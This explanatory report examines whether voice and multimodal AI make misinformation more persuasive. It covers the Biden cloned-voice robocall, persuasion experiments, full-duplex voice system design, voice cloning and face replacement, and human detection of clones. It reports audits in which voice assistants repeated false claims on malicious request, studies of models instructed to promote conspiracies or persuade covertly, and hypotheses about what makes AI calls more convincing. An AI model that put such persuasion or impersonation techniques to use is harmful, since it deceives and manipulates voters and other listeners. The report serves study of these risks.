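# Voice and Multimodal AI as Tools of Misinformation and Persuasion

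## The question and how persuasion is measured

A multimodal chat model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one modality, such as text, speech, still images or video, within a conversation. Current models can talk in real time, in voices that are hard to tell from human ones, and can process input from a phone's camera. Campaigners, regulators and developers worry that these abilities will make falsehoods easier to spread and more persuasive. Most of the strong evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in text, so it is unclear how much a voice or a face adds.

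On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which what sounded like President Biden urged them to "save your vote for the November election." The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, included "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's, and had an acquaintance produce the audio by voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. The audio cost $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, with caller ID showing a number that belonged to the household of a former state Democratic chair. The script falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, as Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time.

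The same false claim could reach a voter in three forms. As a social media post, it is one sentence, identical for everyone, and a voter who remembers voting in both elections last time scrolls past it. In a typed chat, she can object, and the model replies that the rule changed this year and cites an invented statute. In a phone call with a conversational AI, she gets the same reply in a friendly, unhurried voice. If the system is full-duplex (able to listen and speak at the same time), she can also interrupt it as she would a person.

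The chat differs from the post in that it can answer, and the call adds a voice. Comparing the post with the call changes both factors at once, so it can't show which one caused any difference in persuasion. Kramer's recording was a fourth combination, a voice with no conversation, because listeners could interact only by pressing two to leave the calling list. It was a static message, meaning a fixed text, recording or video that does not respond to its audience.

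AI callers that can hold a conversation already exist. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,300 US adults talked politics by phone with an AI caller. A Republican operative cited in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to start phoning voters to win them over.

### Misinformation, persuasion and manipulation

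The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and misinformation as false or misleading content shared without harmful intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* page also distinguishes the two by intent, but limits both terms to false information. The Commission's broader definitions suit AI better because a model can mislead by selecting true statements.

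So a voter who believed the fake Biden and warned her neighbour was spreading misinformation. Whether Kramer was spreading disinformation depends on his intent, which is hard to prove even though he admitted writing the script. The regulator concluded that he meant to defraud and cause harm. Kramer told a jury that he had staged the calls as a warning about AI, and the jury acquitted him on every charge, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

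Persuasion is a broader term and doesn't require falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), use it to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues build on that work at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), defining persuasion as any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and offers facts, reasons and evidence that the other person is free to weigh. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

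Other writers define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect, which excludes manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The usual measure of persuasion, movement on an opinion scale, does not capture this distinction. A ten-point shift gets the same score whether the person heard sound evidence or an invented statute. Akbulut and colleagues therefore counted manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from the change in people's views, and found that more frequent cues did not consistently predict more success.

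In computer security, a system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. Applied to persuasion, the term covers the ways someone can put a system to harmful use, and the target is the listener rather than the computer. Kramer had a cloned voice, a caller-ID field he could falsify and a list of likely Democratic voters. A multimodal chat model adds live answers to objections, a microphone that picks up how the listener sounds and perhaps a camera that shows the room. Experiments are needed to establish whether any of these works on people.

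### Where the falsehood comes from

Kramer chose what his recording would convey, but a chat model can also produce a falsehood that nobody asked for, by getting a fact wrong or favoring one side. The day before the November 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates to people who had asked for information.

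*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a small audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, shows both sources in voice systems. It tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims, putting each claim in three ways: an innocent question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was, and a malicious request for a script narrating it as fact. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood in 5% of innocent, 10% of leading and 50% of malicious requests. The figures for Gemini Live were 5%, 20% and 45%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, which takes them from NewsGuard's chart. (NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about which of the two had the 50% and which the 45%, but its totals of 13 in 60 for ChatGPT and 14 in 60 for Gemini fit only the figures given here.) Amazon's Alexa+ never repeated a claim. With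 20 claims per condition, each answer counts for five percentage points, so ChatGPT and Gemini differ by only one claim under malicious requests. The increase from innocent to malicious requests is far too large to dismiss in the same way. No listeners took part, so the audit shows only what voice assistants will produce and doesn't measure whether anyone would believe it.

The evidence on how deliberate misuse affects belief comes from text. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing the models to use only accurate information sharply weakened their case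 for the conspiracies.

A model instructed to persuade can produce falsehoods even when no one instructs it to lie. In the large text experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), about a fifth of the checkable claims that models made while arguing a side were inaccurate. A safeguard that only looks for malicious instructions would miss these inaccuracies.

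### Reading a persuasion experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' design is a good model for the other studies. Each of their 76,977 UK participants got one political issue and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. Participants were then randomly assigned to different conditions. Those in the treatment group exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average post-treatment opinion between the treatment and control groups.

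Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the message caused a difference between groups, because it makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The phone experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion* used it to isolate a single feature of speech. Every AI caller worked from the same prompt, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to hear a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice.

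In an invented example, 1,500 voters rate the statement "voting in the primary uses up your vote in November" from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). A researcher randomly splits them into three groups of 500. One group takes a phone call from an AI that argues that the statement is true, another gets the same argument in a typed chat, and the control group chats with an AI about recipes.

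| Invented data: average rating | Before | Right after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 30 | 41 | 36 |
| Typed chat | 30 | 39 | 35 |
| Control | 30 | 32 | 32 |

The phone group rose by 11 points, but the control group also rose by 2 even though nobody argued with them, perhaps because being asked the question raised doubts. The persuasive effect of the call is therefore 41 − 32 = 9 points, and that of the chat is 7.

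A different sample of 1,500 voters would have given slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true effect 95% of the time over many repetitions of the experiment. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.26 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, on either side of the measured difference. That gives 6.5 to 11.5 points for the call and 4.5 to 9.5 for the chat. Neither range includes zero, which is evidence that both changed voters' minds.

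The voice call beat the text chat by 2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.5, so the data are consistent with voice adding four points or nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, the researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group, more than three times as many as in this study. Asking people's opinion beforehand and adjusting for it narrows the interval, but showing that voice persuades better than text still takes a much bigger study than showing that voice persuades at all.

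After four weeks, the call's effect has shrunk to 36 − 32 = 4 points, a bit under half its initial size. Real effects fade similarly. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

Published effects need to be compared with care because control groups differ. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one answer, so their figures measure how much a chat with the model adds to the effect of slanted written information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with no persuasion, which will tend to give a larger number for the same model. Relative figures can also mislead. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which is a gain of 2.94 points.

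Simon compares the typical ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it. An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved almost the whole length of the scale.

The hardest thing to infer from such a study is what would happen outside it. Hackenburg's participants were paid and stayed for nine minutes on average. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about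 the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The small effect reflects both how convincing the chatbot was and how often the policy came up, and a campaign would face both problems. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies does not carry over to the real world. That seems too strong, because covert campaigns have good reason to stay hidden, but the burden of proof has shifted towards people who would treat survey results as forecasts.

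### Four claims about voice and vision

The fear that voice and vision make AI a better instrument of falsehood breaks down into four claims, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that people find a falsehood more believable when they hear or see it than when they read it. To test this, researchers have to present the same words in each modality and ask people how true they seem. Whether people can spot a cloned voice is a separate question, because a listener may mistake a clone for the real person and still disbelieve what it says, or know she is talking to a machine and still change her mind. Hackenburg's participants shifted their views even though the consent form had told them they might be talking to an AI.

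Some also claim that people trust a machine more when it sounds human. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document for a model that could speak, that a human-like voice might worsen people's misplaced trust in false answers. OpenAI predicted this effect but did not measure it. Trust is a rating of the speaker, so researchers can find that people trust a voice more without finding that they adopt the opinions they hear.

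Tailoring means adapting a message to what is known or inferred about the recipient. From a camera and a microphone, a model might infer a good deal about a person's age, mood or surroundings that it would not learn from a typed message. This matters only if the model guesses correctly and the tailored message persuades people more than a generic one.

The claim about cost is different because a call that persuades no better than a human canvasser could still matter if it were cheap enough to make by the million. Kramer paid $150 for a recording that could not answer questions. For a caller that can, the figure to watch now is the cost per person who picks up, stays on the line and changes their mind.

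## How AI systems hold a spoken conversation

Suppose the voter gets the call from the conversational AI and objects to its claim about the primary. She says "I voted in both," stops to think for a little over half a second, and adds "last time." Her voice rises at the end, as if she had begun to doubt her memory. The AI has to detect when she has finished and reply before the silence gets awkward.

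ChatGPT has had three generations of voice system. Uberti and Malkani (2026), both engineers at OpenAI, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* why the company moved on from the first two. Each generation handles the voter's sentence differently.

### Cascaded systems

A cascaded system chains three models. One turns speech into text, a language model answers in text, and another turns the answer into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

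The language model receives only the words of the voter's sentence, "I voted in both last time," without her prosody (the pitch, loudness, pace and stress of speech). The transcript is the same whether she is flatly contradicting the caller or wavering, though a good canvasser would respond quite differently in each case. The loss also makes the reply worse, because the text-to-speech model has to choose an intonation from the written words without having heard the voter's.

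Delay builds up because each model waits for the one before it, and none can start until a turn detector, a small separate model, registers that the voter has finished speaking. Such detectors rely on silence. If the detector ends her turn after half a second of silence, the system starts answering "I voted in both" while she is still thinking. If it waits for 0.8 seconds, the system gets the whole sentence, but 0.8 seconds of silence then precedes every reply, even when she has spoken without pausing. Background noise can also cause detection errors.

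Because everything in the cascade passes through text, a developer can swap in a better language model without changing the voice, and a filter can check a whole reply before anyone hears it. ChatGPT's cascaded voice mode, Standard Voice, was still available in 2026, with the much newer GPT-5.5 Instant writing the answers.

### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio with no transcript in between. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used one. The model receives the rise in the voter's voice along with her words, so it can respond to her doubt in a reassuring tone. Replies also come sooner because one model replaces three.

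The turn detector remained, though, and could still cut the voter off when she paused after "both." As Uberti and Malkani explain, the model was handling more of the conversation, but still one turn at a time.

Advanced Voice Mode was also worse at answering questions than the models people were typing to. It ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out when its replacement arrived. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.7% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. The replacement scored 84.2% and 75.2% at its highest reasoning setting. If the voter had asked which law had changed, a caller with the older model's abilities would have struggled to answer without making one up.

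### Full-duplex models

The replacement was GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in July 2026 and to outside developers in September. It is full-duplex, meaning it takes in and produces audio at the same time, and it has no separate turn detector. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool such as web search.

GPT-Live processes the voter's speech while she is still saying "I voted in both." During her pause, it can stay silent or say "mhmm" to show that it is following. If she then adds "last time," this causes no error, because the system never marked her turn as finished. If she interrupts its answer with "no, hang on," the model receives those words while it is still talking and can stop.

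The invented timings below show where the silence comes from in each design, assuming the full-duplex model replies as soon as the voter finishes speaking.

| Invented timings, in seconds | Cascaded | Speech-to-speech with turn detector | Full-duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector waits for silence | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
| Speech to text | 0.3 | – | – |
| Model starts its reply | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Text to speech | 0.3 | – | – |
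| Silence the voter hears | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The network adds delay to all three. Delay matters most for a continuous stream, because late audio leaves an audible gap. OpenAI uses WebRTC, a standard technology for live calls, which can stretch the sound slightly when data arrives late and then speed up playback to catch up. The engineers also cut the round trips needed to open a connection from six to one. Before launch, they tested the system silently on real ChatGPT conversations and found that distant servers added delay at several points. Moving the processing closer to users helped.

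A full-duplex model still has to distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a sentence, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* goes too far in concluding that the design removes the need to guess whether a speaker has finished. But the model can judge from the sound and meaning of the speaker's words, and it can recover more gracefully from a mistake. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that long pauses and background noise can still lead to interruptions, and that the model may respond when people nearby are talking to each other.

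The language-learning service Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time. The raters judged qualities such as flow and naturalness, not whether they trusted or agreed with the model.

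### Handing hard questions to a larger model

A model in a live conversation has little time to work out an answer, so GPT-Live passes harder questions to a larger text model and keeps talking while that model runs. If the voter asks which law changed, GPT-Live can tell her it is checking while the text model searches the web, then work the result into the conversation.

The audio and the delegated work run on separate paths, so a slow search delays only its own result. To shorten the wait, OpenAI's server opens a session with the larger model at the start of the call and loads the conversation's initial context. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model still cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response.

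During a long call, the record of the conversation eventually outgrows what the voice model can process at once. The system then condenses the record and prepares a second copy of the model with the shorter version, while the original continues the conversation. Once the copy is ready, the system switches to it without a break in the sound.

At launch, GPT-Live delegated to GPT-5.5. Since September 9, it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and users choose between them with the same controls as in text chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). In October, OpenAI updated the voice model to GPT-Live-1.1 and moved most text chat to two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Because voice and text chat share controls, GPT-Live may have switched to delegating to these newer models too.

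Outside developers can pair GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, and they can connect it to phone lines. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that work GPT-Live delegates to another model reflects that model's safety training. A campaign could therefore use a model with weak safety training to supply the arguments, though GPT-Live's own training would still affect what it would say aloud.

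Delegation also makes the evidence from text more relevant to voice, because the same model that would have written a typed argument can now produce the spoken one. Whatever makes that model persuasive in writing might carry over to a call, but this is a guess until someone compares its spoken and written arguments.

### Rebuilding the transcript

A continuous conversation has no clear turns, but ChatGPT's chat window and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still need them, so a server reconstructs them. As the audio comes in, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The wording, timing and even speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The server finalizes the message once one speaker, human or model, has held the floor for long enough.

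Overlapping speech makes it harder to divide a conversation into messages. If GPT-Live says "mhmm" while the voter is talking, the server doesn't necessarily need to record that as a separate message, but it often should do so for a substantive interjection. Finalizing messages early can fragment the record, while waiting delays the transcript and everything that depends on it. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions, a quick one that can be revised on screen and a final one for its analytics.

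OpenAI warns on its help page that the transcript a user sees afterwards is not a verbatim record. That could matter to anyone investigating a misleading call. The transcript may leave out murmurs of agreement, and it can't show whether the model said "are you sure?" kindly or with scorn, but ChatGPT stores audio clips from these conversations for 30 days. OpenAI also runs safety checks during the conversation, so it doesn't depend on the finished transcript alone.

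### What is on the market

In July 2026, more than 150 million people a week used ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. Voice use has nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out, and almost all of it is now on GPT-Live, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. OpenAI will retire the older Standard and Advanced Voice systems on December 11, except that Advanced Voice will continue to handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can. GPT-Live already accepts still images.

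Google is ahead in this area. Its Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, can watch a camera feed or a screen and speak up when the scene changes, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). Aira, a company that connects blind people with sighted interpreters, is testing a prototype. Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds to produce its first audio, down from just over a second for the previous version, and developers can choose from more than 2,000 preset voices. It also keeps talking while it uses tools, much as GPT-Live does during delegation. A turn-based model could do that too, so this doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Live is full-duplex. McNeal's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (2026) reports that Google has put the model into its Gemini app and its search engine, among other products.

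xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok Voice 3.0 in October. It came first on a speech-to-speech index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI and Google, as Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*, reported. That was seven weeks before Gemini 4 Live appeared. Grok Voice also replies in under a second and is available to developers who build phone agents, according to Levytam (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency*. Anthropic competes here as well: Sunny K S (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, includes its Claude in a comparison of voice assistants.

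The French lab Kyutai developed full-duplex speech before OpenAI, presenting Moshi in 2024 as the first full-duplex spoken language model to work in real time. In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia built on Moshi with PersonaPlex, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Earlier systems also separated speech from reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni combines a "thinker" that generates text with a "talker" that generates speech, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, paired a model that handles the conversation with another that reasons in the background. Open-weight models may lag behind GPT-Live in quality, but when someone runs PersonaPlex on their own computers, no provider monitors the calls.

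### What might make a spoken conversation more persuasive

Several features of these systems could plausibly help a persuader. The ideas that follow are hypotheses, not findings.

The speed of an AI caller's replies probably affects how well it persuades a voter. A caller that takes two seconds to answer sounds like a machine or a person looking for an excuse, and the voter may hang up. A reply within half a second might keep her on the line and leave her less time to think of her next objection. But a faster conversation also lets her raise more objections in five minutes. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by randomly adding a second and a half of silence before the replies of otherwise identical callers.

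If the voter can interrupt whenever she likes and hears "mhmm" while she talks, she may feel that the caller is listening and become more willing to listen in return. She may also say more. Yelp told OpenAI that people who phone its GPT-Live-1 agent speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Those people were doing things such as booking tables and ordering food, but a voter who explained herself at similar length would give the caller material for its arguments. But each interruption also leaves an argument unfinished, and a caller that presents only half its evidence may be less convincing.

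Developers can also set GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A campaign could tell the model to be warm with people who are wavering and brisk with people in a hurry. The right tone may make the same words more convincing, but this hypothesis is hard to test on the newest systems. One model produces both the words and the tone, so changing the instruction about tone may change the words as well. Researchers could test it better on a cascaded system, the design OpenAI is about to retire, because it can send identical text to two different voices.

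Finally, a voter can't reread a phone call. If the AI cites an invented statute, she hears the name once and has to remember it to look it up. In a typed chat, the name stays on the screen, where she can copy it into a search engine. Falsehoods might therefore go undetected more often in speech, although a listener can forget a persuasive argument as easily as a suspicious detail. This hypothesis fits phone calls better than the ChatGPT app, which displays GPT-Live's replies as text while the model speaks them. An inexpensive experiment could test the effect of captions by giving everyone the same kind of spoken conversation and randomly assigning who sees the text.

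## Cloned voices and faces: how they are made and whether people notice

The AI caller in the running example can respond to a voter, but its friendly voice is unfamiliar. Kramer's recording used a voice that nearly every voter knew, but it couldn't answer anyone. A developer can combine the two by giving a cascaded system a cloned voice. The voter would then hear a politician she recognizes respond to her objections. Whether she would notice the imitation depends on how good it is and whether she has reason to doubt it.

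### How voice cloning works

By 2023, voice cloning systems could copy a voice that was not in their training data from only a few seconds to a few minutes of recorded speech, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023).

An encoder, a neural network trained on recordings of many people, turns the sample into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. Two recordings of the same person produce similar lists even when the words differ. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used an encoder that describes each voice with 192 numbers to find pairs of people who sound alike. An individual number may not correspond to anything a listener could name, such as hoarseness, but together the numbers capture much of what makes a voice recognizable.

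A generator (or decoder) then combines the description with a new text to produce speech, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. Some generators first predict how the sound's frequencies will change over time, then convert that prediction into audio. Others break audio into small coded units and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. The generator has already learned from many speakers how to turn text into speech, so it needs no further training to imitate a new speaker. It can also produce words that the sample doesn't contain, so a clone of Biden's voice could say "malarkey" even if he didn't say it in the sample.

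Voice conversion starts from another person's speech instead of text. The system keeps the words but changes the voice to the target's. If it is fast enough, an impostor can improvise answers in the target's voice.

Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that voice clones often reproduce a speaker's changes in pitch, a part of prosody, poorly. In *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices*, clones made from about a minute of speech copied healthy voices well but rough or breathy ones poorly. A clone may therefore sound like a person without matching their delivery, and someone who knows the person well has the best chance of noticing.

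Cloning a voice takes little skill or money. Kramer's acquaintance used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

### Live face replacement and talking avatars

Live face replacement needs someone in front of a camera. In each frame, the software finds that person's face and measures its expression and angle. A generator draws the target's face with the same expression and angle, and the software blends it into the picture. The software has to repeat this many times a second to keep up with a call. A single public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card are enough, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026).

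A photo gives the generator little information about how the face looks when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of it. Some identity checks exploit this weakness by asking people to make gestures. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested various gestures in 108 live sessions with six people and found that some gave detection software little or no help. The study included no human viewers, so it doesn't show whether a colleague on a video call would notice any flaws.

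A talking avatar doesn't need a performer. A model takes an image of a face and a soundtrack, then generates lip and head movements to match the sound. The soundtrack can come from a conversational AI, so an avatar could hold a video call by itself, whereas a face swap requires a human impostor on each call. Lip-syncing is a more limited technique that changes only the mouth in an existing video.

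### Telling clones from real voices

A clone can fail because it doesn't sound like the right person or because it doesn't sound human. Barrington and colleagues tested both with ElevenLabs clones of 220 US speakers. To test identity, they had 304 listeners hear pairs of clips with different words and judge whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't mention AI. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% when one of the two was a clone, and 11% when the clips were real recordings of two people with similar voices.

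The clones preserved most of a speaker's identity, but the listeners had heard only a few seconds of a stranger's voice. An employee listening to her boss, or a voter listening to a president, can compare the voice with years of memories. But they may listen less carefully, because nobody has asked them to compare voices.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This advice may become less useful, because the clones in the study were recordings, and a full-duplex model can answer such questions fluently.

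*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a bleaker result with the same company's technology. Lavan's team cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners heard the same real voices mixed with generic ElevenLabs voices, designed by choosing an age, gender and accent. They called the generic voices human only 41% of the time and the real ones 81%. In these 2024 tests, artificial voices were more convincing when they copied a real person.

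The real recordings were the same in both groups, but listeners judged them "human" 62% of the time in one group and 81% in the other. People seem to judge a voice partly by comparison with others they have just heard, and good clones made them doubt real speakers.

Editing is one likely reason Barrington's listeners did so much better with clones than Lavan's. The six recordings that everyone in Barrington's study classified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and several "ums." Lavan's team removed breaths, noise and hesitations from both real and artificial clips. They also used more audio for each clone, and Barrington's listeners had heard labeled examples of real and fake voices beforehand.

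Hesitations are a poor safeguard because a scammer can write them into the script. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripted hesitations in the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes. Two stock voices from the company Play.ht and two American men spoke identical scripts, with every "uh" in the same place. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often citing pauses and filler words. With only four voices, the result may depend heavily on how naturally those two men read, but it shows how badly such cues can mislead listeners.

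Training improves people's ability to detect fake voices only slightly at best. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that 529 listeners caught 73% of speech deepfakes in English and Mandarin, and that giving them examples improved results only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make their judgments more accurate.

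Being good at spotting fake faces doesn't seem to help people spot fake voices either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) gave 172 young adults still faces from Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and the voice recordings and ElevenLabs clones from Lavan's study. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54.0% of the voices, and skill at one barely predicted skill at the other. Their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well for faces but not for voices. The study came out in June 2026, but its clones date from 2024, so it can't show how well people would detect today's cloned voices.

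### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, the share of fakes that people catch, means little without the false alarm rate, the share of real voices that they wrongly call fake. A listener who calls every clip fake catches 100% of the fakes without hearing any difference between them and real voices.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The fakes came from 138 systems, from older research models to commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, where Müller also works. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, so by this measure alone, listeners seem to have kept up with the technology.

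But players recognized only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%, so the share they mistook for fakes (the false alarm rate) rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. The gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate shrank from 45.6 points (72.9 − 27.3) to 35.3 points (71.2 − 35.9).

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more skeptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in fake ones. Skepticism probably explains only part of the change. If it alone had grown, players would have doubted more real voices and caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. They also got worse at telling the two apart, most likely because the fakes improved. Some of the real clips also came from newer collections, so part of the change may be due to the recordings rather than the listeners.

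Fakes are rarer outside the game, so false alarms matter more there. Suppose the voter gets 1,000 phone calls, 10 of them in cloned voices, and judges them as well as the 2026 players did. She catches 71.2% of the clones, or about 7, and mistakes 35.9% of the genuine callers, or about 355, for fakes. Only about 2% of the 362 calls she labels fake are clones. In the game, where half the clips were fake, the same accuracy would make about 66% of the "fake" labels correct.

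The table compares the main voice studies using the same measures. The false alarm rate is 100% minus the share of real voices that listeners recognized as real.

| Study | Artificial voices | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 28.2 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic ElevenLabs voices | 59% | 19% | 40 |
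| Ivory and colleagues | Lavan's clones | 51.4% | 43.5% | 7.9 |
| Müller and Choong | All 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35.3 |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial services only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 25.4 |

Müller and Choong's overall figure overstates how well people can spot fake voices, because many of the 138 systems are old or easy to spot. A scammer would presumably use a good commercial service, and people's hit rate for those is ten points lower. Müller and Choong's own detection software was right 94.5% of the time, but they caution that such software often does poorly on generators it wasn't trained on. Every voice in the table was a recording, so it is an open question how well people would spot a cloned voice in a live conversation.

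### When there is a picture as well

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that video made fabricated speeches easier to detect. They presented 32 speeches by Biden and Trump, half of them fabricated, in different formats. In the first experiment, voice actors spoke the fabricated speeches, and the 501 participants told real from fake 57% of the time from transcripts, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound.

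In a later experiment with 1,006 people, the researchers replaced the actors with a text-to-speech system fine-tuned on the presidents' voices. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video. The drop from 81% to 65% for audio overstates the effect of the synthetic voices, because the researchers also stopped telling participants after each answer whether they were right. A fairer comparison is an experiment that mixed both kinds of fake video, in which people caught 83% of those with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one.

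Video probably helped people detect the fakes because the pictures had flaws. The team altered the speakers' mouths with software from 2023 or earlier, so people could also notice imperfect lip movements. Genuine footage had the opposite effect in another experiment, where the researchers laid an actor's imitation over real footage of the president giving the same speech. People recognized the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they could see the footage. As face generators improve, video may stop helping people detect a fake voice and start making them more likely to believe it. Other experiments test whether video also changes more minds than text.

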